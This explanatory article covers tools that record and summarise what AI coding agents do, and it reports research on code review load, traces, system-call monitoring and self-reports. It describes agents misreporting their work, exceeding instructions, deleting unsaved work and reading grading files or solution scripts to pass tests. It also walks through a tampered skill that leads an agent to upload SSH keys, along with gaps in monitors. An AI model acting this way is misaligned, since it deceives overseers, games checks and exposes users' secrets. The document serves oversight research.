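# Observability tools for AI coding agents: how they direct human review, and whether they help

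## What coding agents leave for people to review, and why attention is short

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to complete a software task. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are well-known examples. Observability tools record what an agent does and condense the record into something a person can check, such as a summary, a timeline, a warning or a list of changes to read first. Software teams have long used similar tools to monitor servers and databases. Coding agents gave these tools a new use because an agent can take hundreds of actions on one task and produce more code than its user will read.

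Observability tools are worth having if people are short of time to check agents' work and if that work contains faults that a targeted review would find. A small invented example shows what agents leave for people to review.

### One bug fix, from request to pull request

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that a shop's monthly sales export for March is missing every order from the 31st, and asks for a fix. A *run* is the working session that starts with this message and ends when the agent hands back control. The agent searches the project for the export code, opens three files and finds a line that keeps only orders with a timestamp earlier than midnight at the start of 31 March. It changes "earlier than" to "earlier than or equal to", writes a new test containing an order dated 31 March and runs the test suite. Every test passes. Each search, file read, edit and command is a *tool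 call*, an action that the agent asks its software environment to perform. Finally, the agent opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the main code.

The run leaves four things behind. The *trace* is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and their results, perhaps twenty entries here. The *self-report* is the agent's closing message, which might read, "Orders from the last day of the month now appear in the export. All tests pass." The *diff* shows line by line what the change adds and removes, in this case one altered comparison and a dozen new lines of test code. The fourth is the test results, which show every test passing.

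The fix does not work. The order in the new test has a date but no time, so the software stores it as midnight, and the altered comparison includes midnight. A real customer ordered at 14:05 on the 31st, which is later than midnight, so the export still drops the order. This is a *silent defect*, a fault that no failing test or error message reveals.

The test results are accurate, but the tests use an order that no customer would place. The diff looks sensible to anyone who does not know how the shop stores its timestamps. The first sentence of the self-report is false, though the second is true. The best clue is in the trace, which shows that the agent never ran the export on real orders. Doing so would have been a *verifying action*, one that could show whether the claim is true. A reader has to notice that this action is missing from twenty entries, or from several hundred in a longer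 run.

### Observability and the people who rely on it

Observability here means inferring what a system did from its outputs. The word comes from control theory, where a system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. The self-report and test results in the example don't meet that standard, because a correct fix could have produced exactly the same ones. A tool can only show differences that are present in the outputs it reads. Below, *signal* means anything a tool derives from those outputs to guide a person, whether a summary, a score, a colour or a rank.

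The developer who started the run is present while it happens. She knows what she wanted and can stop the agent halfway, but the trace scrolls past faster than she can follow it. The colleague who reviews the pull request later decides whether the change is fit to merge, typically using the diff, a description and the test results, without the trace. A safety or security team monitors many people's runs to find those in which an agent did something forbidden, such as reading a password file or deleting a database.

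No such team can read every run, so it relies on a *monitor*, an automated checker that marks, or *flags*, some runs for human review, using fixed rules or another model. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and that a monitor flags 8 of those and also 50 of the 990 sound ones. Its *catch rate* is 80% and its *false alarm rate* is about 5%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged runs that are faulty, is 8 in 58, or 14%. Reviewers therefore spend most of their time on sound runs, even though the monitor catches most faulty runs and flags few sound ones.

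### Are reviewers short of attention?

In a working paper, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard University, examined how agents affected more than 700 software firms. Their data come from Jellyfish, a company whose software measures the work of engineering teams. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that the data cover 300 million work events, such as commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests, from over 700,000 employees between 2021 and March 2026. Chen and Stratton worked out when each firm began using assistants, which complete code that people mostly write themselves, and agents, which write and submit code from an instruction. They then used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted.

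After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports no statistically significant change in the rate at which firms closed Issues and Epics (the tickets that track tasks and large features in systems such as Jira), or in the size or complexity of those tickets. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of employees who review code grew by 14%.

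The design has known weaknesses. Firms choose when to adopt, and a firm that buys agents because it is about to take on a large project would show more code and longer queues anyway. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that 95% of the firms had agents by the end of the period, which leaves few non-adopters to compare with in the latest and most interesting months. The firms are also all Jellyfish customers. Chen and Stratton's *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, an earlier analysis of Jellyfish records, used only client firms that had opted into research. Finally, a result that is not statistically significant does not rule out a modest rise in finished software.

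More importantly, the number of days until a pull request merges doesn't measure the hours people spend reading it. If pull requests rose by 23% and the share of reviewers by 14% with employment unchanged, each reviewer had only about 8% more pull requests to handle. That increase seems too small to explain a 49% longer wait. The near-doubling in requests for changes is a more natural explanation, because each pull request sent back to its author makes at least one extra round trip. The 35% rise in comments is also ambiguous, because it may include comments by AI reviewers, which made up 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, according to UA.News. If it does, and if there were hardly any such comments before, comments by people rose by only about 4% per pull request.

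The extra automated review is still limited. About 80% of the firms used it in some form by March 2026, but Infobae reports that AI agents took part in only 10.8% of pull requests. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* gives the same percentage, but as the share of all reviews that the agents carried out.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a single company that had imposed a "2x" mandate on its developers. As the AI-authored share of its pull requests grew to about 90%, the number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its level of early 2025. The pool of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped by replacing part of human review with automated review.

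The usual crude measures showed no decline in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, rose to 1.4 times their old number per developer, but all pull requests rose to 1.8 times, so reverts became rarer relative to output. The paper discounts the merge rate because, if approval becomes more lenient or automated, the same share can be merged whatever the quality. It gives more weight to reverts, which happen after merging. But someone must notice a fault before undoing it, and in the example above nobody would revert the export fix until an accountant noticed that orders were missing.

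The same study compared AI-authored pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change. The AI-authored ones took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This measure excludes the wait for that first review, so the wait cannot explain the difference.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than people's in every month observed in the repositories it sampled. Both results can be right, because a firm's whole queue can slow down after it adopts agents while the agents' own pull requests still merge faster than the rest, particularly if agents get the easier jobs. The raw median also doesn't adjust for author or size. The same study found that most projects rarely merge without review, with a median rate per project near 0% for both agents'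 and people's work. Projects that did so skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but 25% of agents' bug fixes, which suggests that people ration their attention according to risk. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61% of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, but it counted every pull request equally, which gives the busiest projects most of the weight.

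*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes the most direct attempt to measure reviewers' attention, by counting human comments per thousand lines of code. It covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. The rate fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI use, which converged on the lower rate of the AI-written ones. The paper calls this suggestive of reduced attention. That caution is justified, because longer but more repetitive code would also lower the rate, as would automated reviewers that make the obvious remarks first.

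The strongest evidence that reviewers are stretched comes from a single company, where the review load per person doubled. Reviewers are plausibly stretched across other firms too, but the evidence is indirect because hardly anyone has measured how long reviewers spend reading.

### The dispute over the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck and that firms should invest in reviewing capacity, not only in producing more code. In a survey of 1,528 practitioners by GitLab, which sells a software development platform, 85% said that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it, according to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*

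Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, disputes that review is the bottleneck and proposes counting the changes that have passed review but not yet reached users. If the number is well above zero, it argues, work is piling up after review, and the real constraint is a later step such as a manual check before release, a change approval board or a clumsy route into production. By its figures, 92% of teams release changes in batches and 8% release them one by one, so only the 8% could be right to blame review. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* similarly attributes delays to product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes. But it also quotes Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who named verification, code review and security as the places where her team now gets stuck.

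Octopus Deploy's test proves less than the company claims. A team that ships its merged changes every Friday makes each change wait up to a week, but the schedule does not limit how many changes go out. If review slows down, Friday's batch is smaller. A pile of approved changes points to a constraint only where something limits the batch size, as an approval board with a fixed agenda might.

There is, however, a gap in Chen and Stratton's evidence. They observed a longer wait before merging and a flat count of closed tickets, but they inferred the link between the two. Jellyfish, writing about a preliminary version of the paper that covered 500 companies, offered other possible reasons why faster coding had not produced more features. Teams may spend the time they save on testing and overdue repairs, firms may be using AI for minor work, and the gains may need longer to show. Jellyfish also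 said at the time that pull requests were getting through the process faster, which is hard to reconcile with the later 49%. The difference may be because the earlier data reflected assistants more than agents.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoid naming a single stage. They attribute the gap between code and releases to human bottlenecks in the production chain. IT Brew gives their results for agents that work alongside a developer in real time: 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests, 20% more software releases. From such gaps they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The number describes how easily one input replaces the other. At zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The textbook formula with this elasticity, giving AI effort A and human effort H equal weight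 (an assumption made here for illustration), is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is output. Start with A and H both equal to 1, so that Y is 1, and let A grow without limit while H stays put. Output then approaches 2^(1/3), about 1.26. Boundless AI effort would buy 26% more software, and the rest would wait for people.

The estimate does not identify which people these are. The dispute mostly affects how much tools that direct review could speed up delivery. If approval boards hold everything up, better review tools will not speed up delivery, but they could still help a reviewer who has twice as many pull requests as before find the faulty ones.

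### What goes wrong in runs

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used developers' complaints to find agents' faults. They collected logs from 1,639 public code repositories, covering 20,574 sessions in which developers used agents in a code editor or from the command line. Each log interleaves the user's messages, the agent's replies and its tool calls. The language model GPT-5.4 searched the logs for misalignment, which the study defines as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates as unsupported by the log, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two human experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93%.

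The episodes fall into seven forms. One episode can belong to several, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Typical case | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misreading what the developer wants | Building endless scrolling when asked for pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
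| Inaccurate self-report | Claiming that an upload or a test succeeded when it had not | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Faulty code | Breaking a feature that used to work | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | Blaming a cache for an error in one file | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Going beyond the task | Editing code after a question that asked only for an explanation | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
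| Errors in operating the environment | Malformed commands, wrong paths | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Faulty code, which tests and diffs are best at exposing, is the fourth most common form. The three more common forms concern how the work relates to what the developer asked for or was told, and a reviewer who sees only the diff has little basis for judging them. Tang and colleagues point out that the two columns on the right compare settings and not just interfaces, because the agents and tasks also differed.

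In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage to the code or its surroundings. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to undo. In one, an agent finalised a release without confirmation, and in another, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These proportions rest on the study's least reliable labels. The model's severity labels matched the human experts' in 64% of the cases checked, compared with 84% for its labels of the episode's form.

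Only 1,504 of the episodes (9.3%) were visibly resolved within the log. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself unprompted. The study includes an episode only if a developer pushed back, so errors that an agent caught before anyone objected were unlikely to be counted, and the logs don't show how the other 90.7% of episodes ended. The 91.5% figure therefore can't be read as the share of all agent errors that people must correct.

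The same definition excludes silent defects. If the developer in the example had thanked the agent and merged the export fix, her session would have been recorded with no misalignment. Tang and colleagues therefore measured only the part of the problem that people already notice, mostly among early adopters who publish their logs. Experiments with deliberately planted faults are better suited to measuring how much people miss.

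Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of misalignment per user message fell, but instruction violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the cases. The share of instruction violations grew in both editor and command-line agents when each was analysed separately. The growth in the share of inaccurate self-reports is statistically significant only when the two groups are pooled, so it may be partly due to the shift towards command-line agents, which had more inaccurate self-reports to begin with.

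The conversation logs often did not show why an agent had gone wrong. The study could not determine a cause for 27% of the episodes. The figure was close to half for faulty code and inaccurate self-reports, because the explanation lay in the state of the project or in what happened when a command ran, and the logs contained neither.

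## Recording what the agent did

Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of some episodes, and fuller recordings might have explained more of them. Whoever sets up a recording decides where to observe the agent, what to store and how long to keep it.

The simplest way to observe an agent is to read the log that the agent program writes of its own activity. A plug-in can instead collect events from the coding tool as they happen, often through *hooks*, which are points where the coding tool runs extra code, such as just before each tool call. A separate program, running outside the agent's process, can also record at the operating-system level which files and network connections the agent's commands use.

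### How spans make up a trace

Many observability products build traces from *spans*. A span is a record of one operation, such as a request to the model or a test command. It has a name, start and end times, a status, and labelled details called attributes. Every span except the first includes the ID of its parent, the span for the larger operation it belongs to, so software can assemble the spans into a tree.

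OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives AI agents' spans shared names so that one company's product can read another's records. A call to an agent is an `invoke_agent` span, and a call to a model is a `chat` span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* adds `execute_tool` for a tool call. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project still labelled these names as in development on 21 August 2026 and had made no official release, so they may still change.

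Anthropic's Claude Code builds a similar tree with its own span names, listed in its documentation. Each user prompt starts an `interaction` span. Requests to the model become `llm_request` spans. Tool calls become `tool` spans, with separate child spans for waiting for the user's permission and for running the tool. When an agent hands part of a job to a *sub-agent*, a second agent with its own instructions, the sub-agent's spans nest under the `tool` span that started it.

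Suppose a developer asks an agent whether refunds still work after an upgrade. The agent delegates the question to a sub-agent, which tries to run the refund tests. The test command cannot reach its database and ends in an error. The sub-agent reads some code instead and replies that refunds look fine. Leaving out permission waits and a few other spans, the trace might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Name | What happens | Seconds | Error |
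|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `interaction` | The whole run | 60 | No |
| 2 | 1 | `llm_request` | The agent's model delegates the check | 5 | No |
| 3 | 1 | `tool` | The sub-agent works | 48 | No |
| 4 | 3 | `llm_request` | The sub-agent's model picks a test command | 6 | No |
| 5 | 3 | `tool` | The test command | 31 | No |
| 6 | 5 | `tool.execution` | The command fails | 30 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | `llm_request` | The sub-agent's model replies that refunds look fine | 9 | No |
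| 8 | 1 | `llm_request` | The agent's model writes "Refunds still work" | 6 | No |

Only span 6 records an error. In Claude Code, `interaction` and `tool` spans never record one, even when a span beneath them does, so a display of only the top two levels would show no errors. Honeycomb, which sells an observability service, warns its customers about errors that appear in a child span but not in its parent. Span 3 accurately records that the sub-agent finished and returned an answer, although no test supported that answer.

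The developer would probably want to read the error message next. Claude Code's spans leave out prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs by default. She can turn outputs on, but Claude Code records a tool's output only when the call succeeds, so the failed command has no output record. OpenTelemetry also defines its tool-result attribute only for successful calls, with a separate attribute for the type of error.

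A trace can also be missing spans without anyone noticing. According to Anthropic, if the server that collects the spans is unreachable, the agent keeps working and the program drops the data without an error message. Killing the process loses any data it has not yet sent. A project's settings file can also turn off an export, unless an administrator has locked the setting. These gaps matter for silent defects, because a missing span is good evidence that the agent skipped a verifying action only if the recording is complete.

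### Watching from the operating system

A log of tool calls is least informative when a tool call starts another program. If an agent runs a script, the log shows the command and the script's output, but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted. Claude Code passes each shell command an identifier that lets the program add its own spans to the trace, but few helper scripts produce spans, and a malicious one wouldn't.

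*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that closes this gap. AgentSpy starts a disposable virtual machine and installs what the task needs before it begins recording, so that the set-up does not count as the agent's behaviour. It then logs the *system calls* made by the agent and every process the agent starts. These are the requests that programs make to the operating system to start another program, open a file or connect to a server. It also logs network traffic to match addresses with server names. AgentSpy does not require changes to the agent or rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

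In the paper's clearest example, an attacker tampers with a *skill*, a folder of instructions and scripts that developers give an agent for a certain kind of job. The skill is for checking academic citations, and the attacker adds a line telling the agent to refresh a cache by running a script. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then performs the expected check. The agent's log contains one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show an upload program opening the key file and connecting to an unfamiliar server. If the agent had printed the script before running it, the log would also have contained the evidence, but agents do not always check a skill's scripts.

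Bühler and colleagues condense each run into counts of the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the hosts (servers) it contacted. To compare runs a and b, they convert the counts of one kind, say hosts, into proportions p and calculate

similarity = Σ min(p_a, p_b) / Σ max(p_a, p_b)

where the sums run over every host in either run. They then average the results for commands, files and hosts. If one run contacts two hosts 10 times and twice, and another contacts them 20 times and 4 times, the similarity of their hosts is 1. If the second run divides its connections equally, it is 0.5.

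They tested the measure on 77 tasks, running the coding agent Codex three times per task with each of three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, a set of runs of one task was more alike than a set that mixed in runs of another task. This was an easy test because the other task was always the one with the least similar skill documentation. A reviewer has to tell sound runs of a task from faulty runs of the same task. A single dangerous act would also barely change the measure. If one run opens files 200 times, and another does the same but also reads a private key once, the similarity of their file accesses is 0.99.

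In 88 of the study's combinations of task and model, all three runs passed the task's tests. Two of the authors independently read AgentSpy's reports on these and disagreed about only two combinations. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18%) and a result reached without the skill's guidance in 15 (17%). In six, the agent read the test files that would grade its work, and in two it used the benchmark's solution script instead of working out the answer. All of these shortcuts occurred with DeepSeek V4 Flash, which accounted for 27 of the 88 combinations.

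The 18% depends on a strict reading of "unrelated", since it includes a run in which an agent that was checking citations searched DuckDuckGo for the suspect ones. A combination also counted if only one of its three runs showed the behaviour, so the share of individual runs was probably lower. More importantly, Bühler and colleagues compared AgentSpy with tests, not with the agents' own logs. Those logs would also show a direct command to open a grading file. The study therefore shows how much can go unnoticed when tests pass, but not how much of that only a system-level record would reveal.

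AgentSpy also applies fixed rules to single system calls, such as raising an alert when a process opens a private key. The team tested these rules on five kinds of attack hidden in skills' scripts. They ran each attack five times, and ran the same task five times without the malicious instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 attacked runs, and AgentSpy caught 14 of those (78%). The four it missed were all backdoors, in which the script added an attacker's address to the project's settings as a place to send code. The agent never sent any code there, so no rule matched. AgentSpy raised no false alarms in the 32 runs where no attack took place, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 9%.

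To measure AgentSpy's overhead, Bühler and colleagues timed 12 combinations of model and task, with ten recorded and ten unrecorded runs of each, and found no statistically significant slowdown. The paper acknowledges that the agents' running times varied so much that the test could detect only large effects. In one comparison, the median was 141 seconds with recording and 107 without, and even this 32% difference was not significant. In eight of the 12 combinations, the recorded runs had the lower median, which can only be chance. The timings also exclude starting the recorder and collecting its data. AgentSpy may well add little overhead, but this experiment can't rule out a moderate slowdown.

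Even a complete list of system calls leaves out a lot. AgentSpy skips most calls on files and connections that are already open, which keeps its logs to a manageable size but means they do not contain what the agent wrote or sent. It also cannot record what a remote server does with a request. For the export bug, a system-level record could show that the agent started the test program and never started the export program, but it would not show the altered comparison.

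### Who wrote each line

When a person and an agent edit the same file in the same editor, activity at the operating-system level shows only that one program saved the file. *FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) therefore records from inside the editor. Its extension for Visual Studio Code follows the log of GitHub Copilot, which can edit files as an agent or suggest inline completions for the code a person is typing. Whenever an agent edit or an accepted completion appears in the log, the extension saves a snapshot of the files with the time and type of event. Snapshots of agent edits also include an identifier that links to the user's prompt. FlightRecorder combines edits made in quick succession into one snapshot, and a viewer colours each character by the snapshot that introduced it. CodeWatcher, an earlier tool, had to infer which code came from AI using clues such as the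 size of an insertion.

Dick and colleagues tried FlightRecorder with 18 computer science students, who spent an hour on a small Python project. Eight worked alone with Copilot and ten worked in pairs. Sixteen of the 18 produced valid data. The pairs hardly edited any code by hand, while the amount of hand editing varied more among those working alone. The study shows what such recordings look like but doesn't report how accurate the attribution is.

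FlightRecorder does not yet save people's edits separately, so whatever a developer types after one snapshot appears in the next, labeled with the agent edit or completion that triggered that snapshot. The extension also captures agent edits before the developer has accepted or rejected them, so researchers must infer rejections from later snapshots. One student's agent edited through the command line instead of the editor's edit function, so the recording has a gap of about half an hour. A system-level recorder would have logged those commands, but not who wrote which line.

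### Actions without reasons

When AgentSpy's reports left an agent's purpose unclear, Bühler and colleagues opened the agent's log. In one run of the citation-checking task, the system-level record showed web searches and a written answer, but the log showed that the searches had found nothing. The agent had declared three citations fabricated because their identifiers looked odd and a search of a publications database returned only loose matches. It was right about all three, so the run passed its tests.

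A log may not show why the agent acted as it did. Bühler and colleagues note that some model providers return the agent's reasoning in encrypted form, so the log shows its actions but not its readable reasoning. A provider may also supply a summary of the reasoning, which can omit the doubt or shortcut that a reviewer would most want to know about.

Even complete reasoning would be text that the model generates, and no recording can establish that it matches the computation behind the action. Suppose the agent in the export example had written that "earlier than or equal to" would include every order from the last day. It might have made the edit for that reason, or it might have produced a familiar pattern along with a plausible explanation. A contradiction between the reasoning and the tool calls is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the text may leave out what drove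 the choice. Monitors that flag runs based on their reasoning have the same problem.

Recording both kinds of evidence together helps. AgentSight, which Bühler and colleagues also discuss, matches each system-level action to the model's message that led to it. A reviewer of the malicious skill could then compare a message about refreshing a cache with a process that opened a private key.

### Cost and privacy

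Full recordings become very large because agents resend their history. At each step, the agent program typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. OpenTelemetry's attribute for a model's input holds that history, so a tool that fills in the attribute on every call stores the first message again each time. If a run makes n calls, and each adds m tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text), the recorded inputs come to

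m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 200 calls of 1,000 tokens each, that is 20.1 million tokens for a conversation of 200,000. Storing each message only once avoids nearly all of the repetition.

Prompts, files and command output can also contain passwords and personal data. For both reasons, OpenTelemetry recommends that tools leave content out unless the user asks for it. A team that wants content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere under separate access controls and put only a reference on the spans. Grafana's *Instrument coding agents* describes plug-ins for coding tools that by default send the model's name, token use, tool names and timing. The user can add prompts and responses, and the software tries to remove secrets from them. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which hosts open-source agent projects, advises removing sensitive data before it leaves the trusted environment. It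 also suggests keeping a "context receipt" for each run, which lists details such as the prompt version, the available tools and the retrieved documents without storing their text.

These defaults are sensible, but they would hide the fact that the agent skipped the verifying action in the export example. A trace with only tool names and timings would show several successful shell commands, but not whether they ran the tests or the export. The text of the commands would be enough to show that. Claude Code has separate settings for tool inputs and tool content, so a team can store the commands without their output, although commands sometimes contain passwords too.

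A record of only the final state of the code or database can miss mistakes the agent made along the way. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran 96 simulated jobs, such as processing orders, and planted a wrong decision in 72. When a repair step followed each failed final check, 99% of the jobs ended in the correct state, but only half had avoided an unsafe operation during the run. An agent could update the wrong order and correct it later, leaving no sign of the mistake in the final state. Wang and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints of the agent's memory and surroundings during the run. For coding agents, a history of the project's files can serve this purpose, and it would supply some of what Tang and colleagues' logs lacked.

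### Which runs to keep, and for how long

To limit cost and exposure, AAIF advises capturing raw content only for sampled runs, failures and debugging. A team that follows this advice might keep the raw content of every failed run and of a random sample of the successful ones. But the software usually counts a run as failed only if an operation raised an error. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must move a medical appointment but keep the old slot until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the old slot first and then finds no other. Every tool call returns a success code, so the software counts the run as successful and the team keeps its raw content only if the run is in the random sample.

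Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and that 40 of them end in an error while the other 60 fail silently. A team that keeps all 40 runs with errors and a random 10% of the other 960 will keep about 6 of the silent failures and lose about 54. Runs with errors will then make up about 87% of the faulty runs in the archive, although they were only 40% of all faulty runs. The team can correct its statistics by counting each randomly sampled run ten times, but it can't recover the lost traces.

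Sampling is more likely to capture faults that recur than rare ones, even when the rare ones are serious. At a sampling rate of 10%, the chance of keeping at least one trace of a fault that occurs n times is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for a single occurrence, 41% for five and 90% for 22.

An error in a trace also doesn't reliably mean that the run went badly. An agent may run a test, see it fail and then fix the code, which is good practice. A rule that keeps every trace containing an error would keep many of these sound runs. A rule that checks only the top span would never find an error in Claude Code's traces. A tool that decides whether to keep a trace when the run starts can't use the outcome, so selecting failed runs requires holding the whole trace until the run ends.

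Discarding a run because it passed its tests would not be safe either. AAIF cites AgentLens, a 2026 study that classed 10.7% of the passing runs in its sample as lucky because the agent had retried blindly, skipped verification or repeatedly broken and repaired code. A team can avoid discarding content too early by storing it separately. Under OpenTelemetry's design, a hook that uploads content to external storage should run whether or not the sampler keeps the spans, so a team can discard some traces and still have their messages.

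The right retention period depends on how long faults take to surface. The accountant in the export example may not notice that the orders of 31 March are missing until she closes the quarter's books weeks later. If the team deletes its traces after 14 days, nobody can check what the agent tested. Keeping everything for a year would solve that, but an intruder could then find a year's worth of customer data and passwords. A team can instead delete messages and file contents early and keep the list of commands, with their times and exit codes, until most faults have had time to appear.

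## Summarising a run and checking the summary

A developer who comes back to an agent after two hours will probably read its self-report before opening the trace, and use the report to decide what else to check. This is safe only if the report is accurate and includes what she needs to know. Several studies from 2026 compared self-reports with traces to see whether they meet these conditions.

### How much of the work a self-report mentions

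Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while agents worked in their code. It holds 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, mostly from Claude Code. A language model split the last message of each session into separate claims, such as "updated the config file" or "all tests pass". Fixed rules matched a claim to a tool call if the claim named that call's file or command, and a model tried to place the remaining claims. *Omission* is the share of tool calls that no claim matches:

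omission = 1 − (tool calls matched by a claim) / (all tool calls)

In the 5,115 sessions with both a self-report and a log of tool calls, the self-report left out 90.6% of the tool calls on average (median 94.9%).

The omission figure sounds worse than it is, because each claim can match at most one tool call. The median session had 59 tool calls and the median report had four claims, so even a perfect report of that length couldn't get omission below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. The mean is a little lower only because some sessions were short, and a report with four claims about eight tool calls could reach 0.5. The medians need not come from the same sessions, but if they did, an omission of 0.949 would be respectable, because it would mean that three of the four claims matched different tool calls.

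Two other choices make omission look more common than it is. Each claim is matched to only one edit, so "I updated all twelve handlers" leaves eleven edits counted as omitted. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also took only the last message of a session as the self-report, although a session can contain several requests, each with its own closing message. Work that the agent described earlier in the session therefore counts as omitted.

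The paper acknowledges that a report covering every action would be as long as the log. The omission figure mostly measures how short the reports are. It counts a skipped file read the same as a skipped deletion, so it doesn't show that agents left out anything important. A more useful study would first identify which tool calls matter to a reviewer. It could start with the 1,148 tool calls in the data that matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions. Nobody has yet counted how many of those the self-reports mentioned.

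The second measure, *recoverability*, has a similar problem. A model read only the self-report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its instructions told it not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken. The score is an F1, which combines the share of the list that is correct with the share of the log that the list covers:

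F1 = 2 × matches / (length of list + length of log)

The mean F1 score was 0.202 and the median 0.143. A reader who lists four actions, all correct, against a log of 59 scores only 8/63, or 0.127, so the median is roughly what a flawless list of four or five actions would get. If everything on a short list is correct, an F1 of 0.202 means that the list covers 11% of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich are therefore too generous when they describe the mean as recovering about a fifth of the log.

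Omissions were only 1.6 percentage points more common in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reviewer therefore can't pick out troubled sessions by how little their reports mention.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, such as "I'll read the config, update the handler and run the tests." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether self-reports describe the plan instead of the work. They translated the plan, the log and the report into sequences of six action types. They then compared pairs of sequences by their *longest common subsequence* (LCS), the longest series of items that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Plan divergence* is the share of the plan that the log does not contain in order:

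divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

*Repair* is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

Suppose the plan is to read, write and run. The agent reads a file, edits another, reads a third and stops. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report is "Updated the handler and ran the tests", which is converted to the steps write and run. The plan contains both of these steps and the log contains only write, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5.

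Mean divergence was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log. Median repair was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But repair rose by 0.077 on average for each 0.1 increase in divergence. Reports tended to track the log when agents followed their plans exactly, but looked more like the abandoned plan when agents departed furthest from it.

If this is right, self-reports are least informative when an agent has changed course, which is when a reviewer most needs them. Part of the pattern may come from how the measures are calculated, though. A log that consists almost entirely of file reads contains little of any plan or report, which raises both divergence and repair, even if the agent wrote the report without regard to the plan. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences hardly changed the result, but that doesn't account for the variety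 of actions in the log. One could test this by giving each session another session's plan, recomputing both measures and checking how much of the relationship remains.

The action types are also coarse, so reading the wrong file counts as carrying out a planned read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that the result does not show intent, or that the reports were wrong about outcomes.

### Claims that the trace does not support

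Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. To check its verdicts, they judged 99 claims by hand without first seeing what the model had decided.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **By hand: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each accepted a claim, chance alone would have produced agreement on 45.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the two achieved:

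kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Treated as a monitor for unsupported claims, the model caught 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 36 others (19%). It judged 35.3% of claims in the whole collection to be unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sensibly drew no conclusions from that number.

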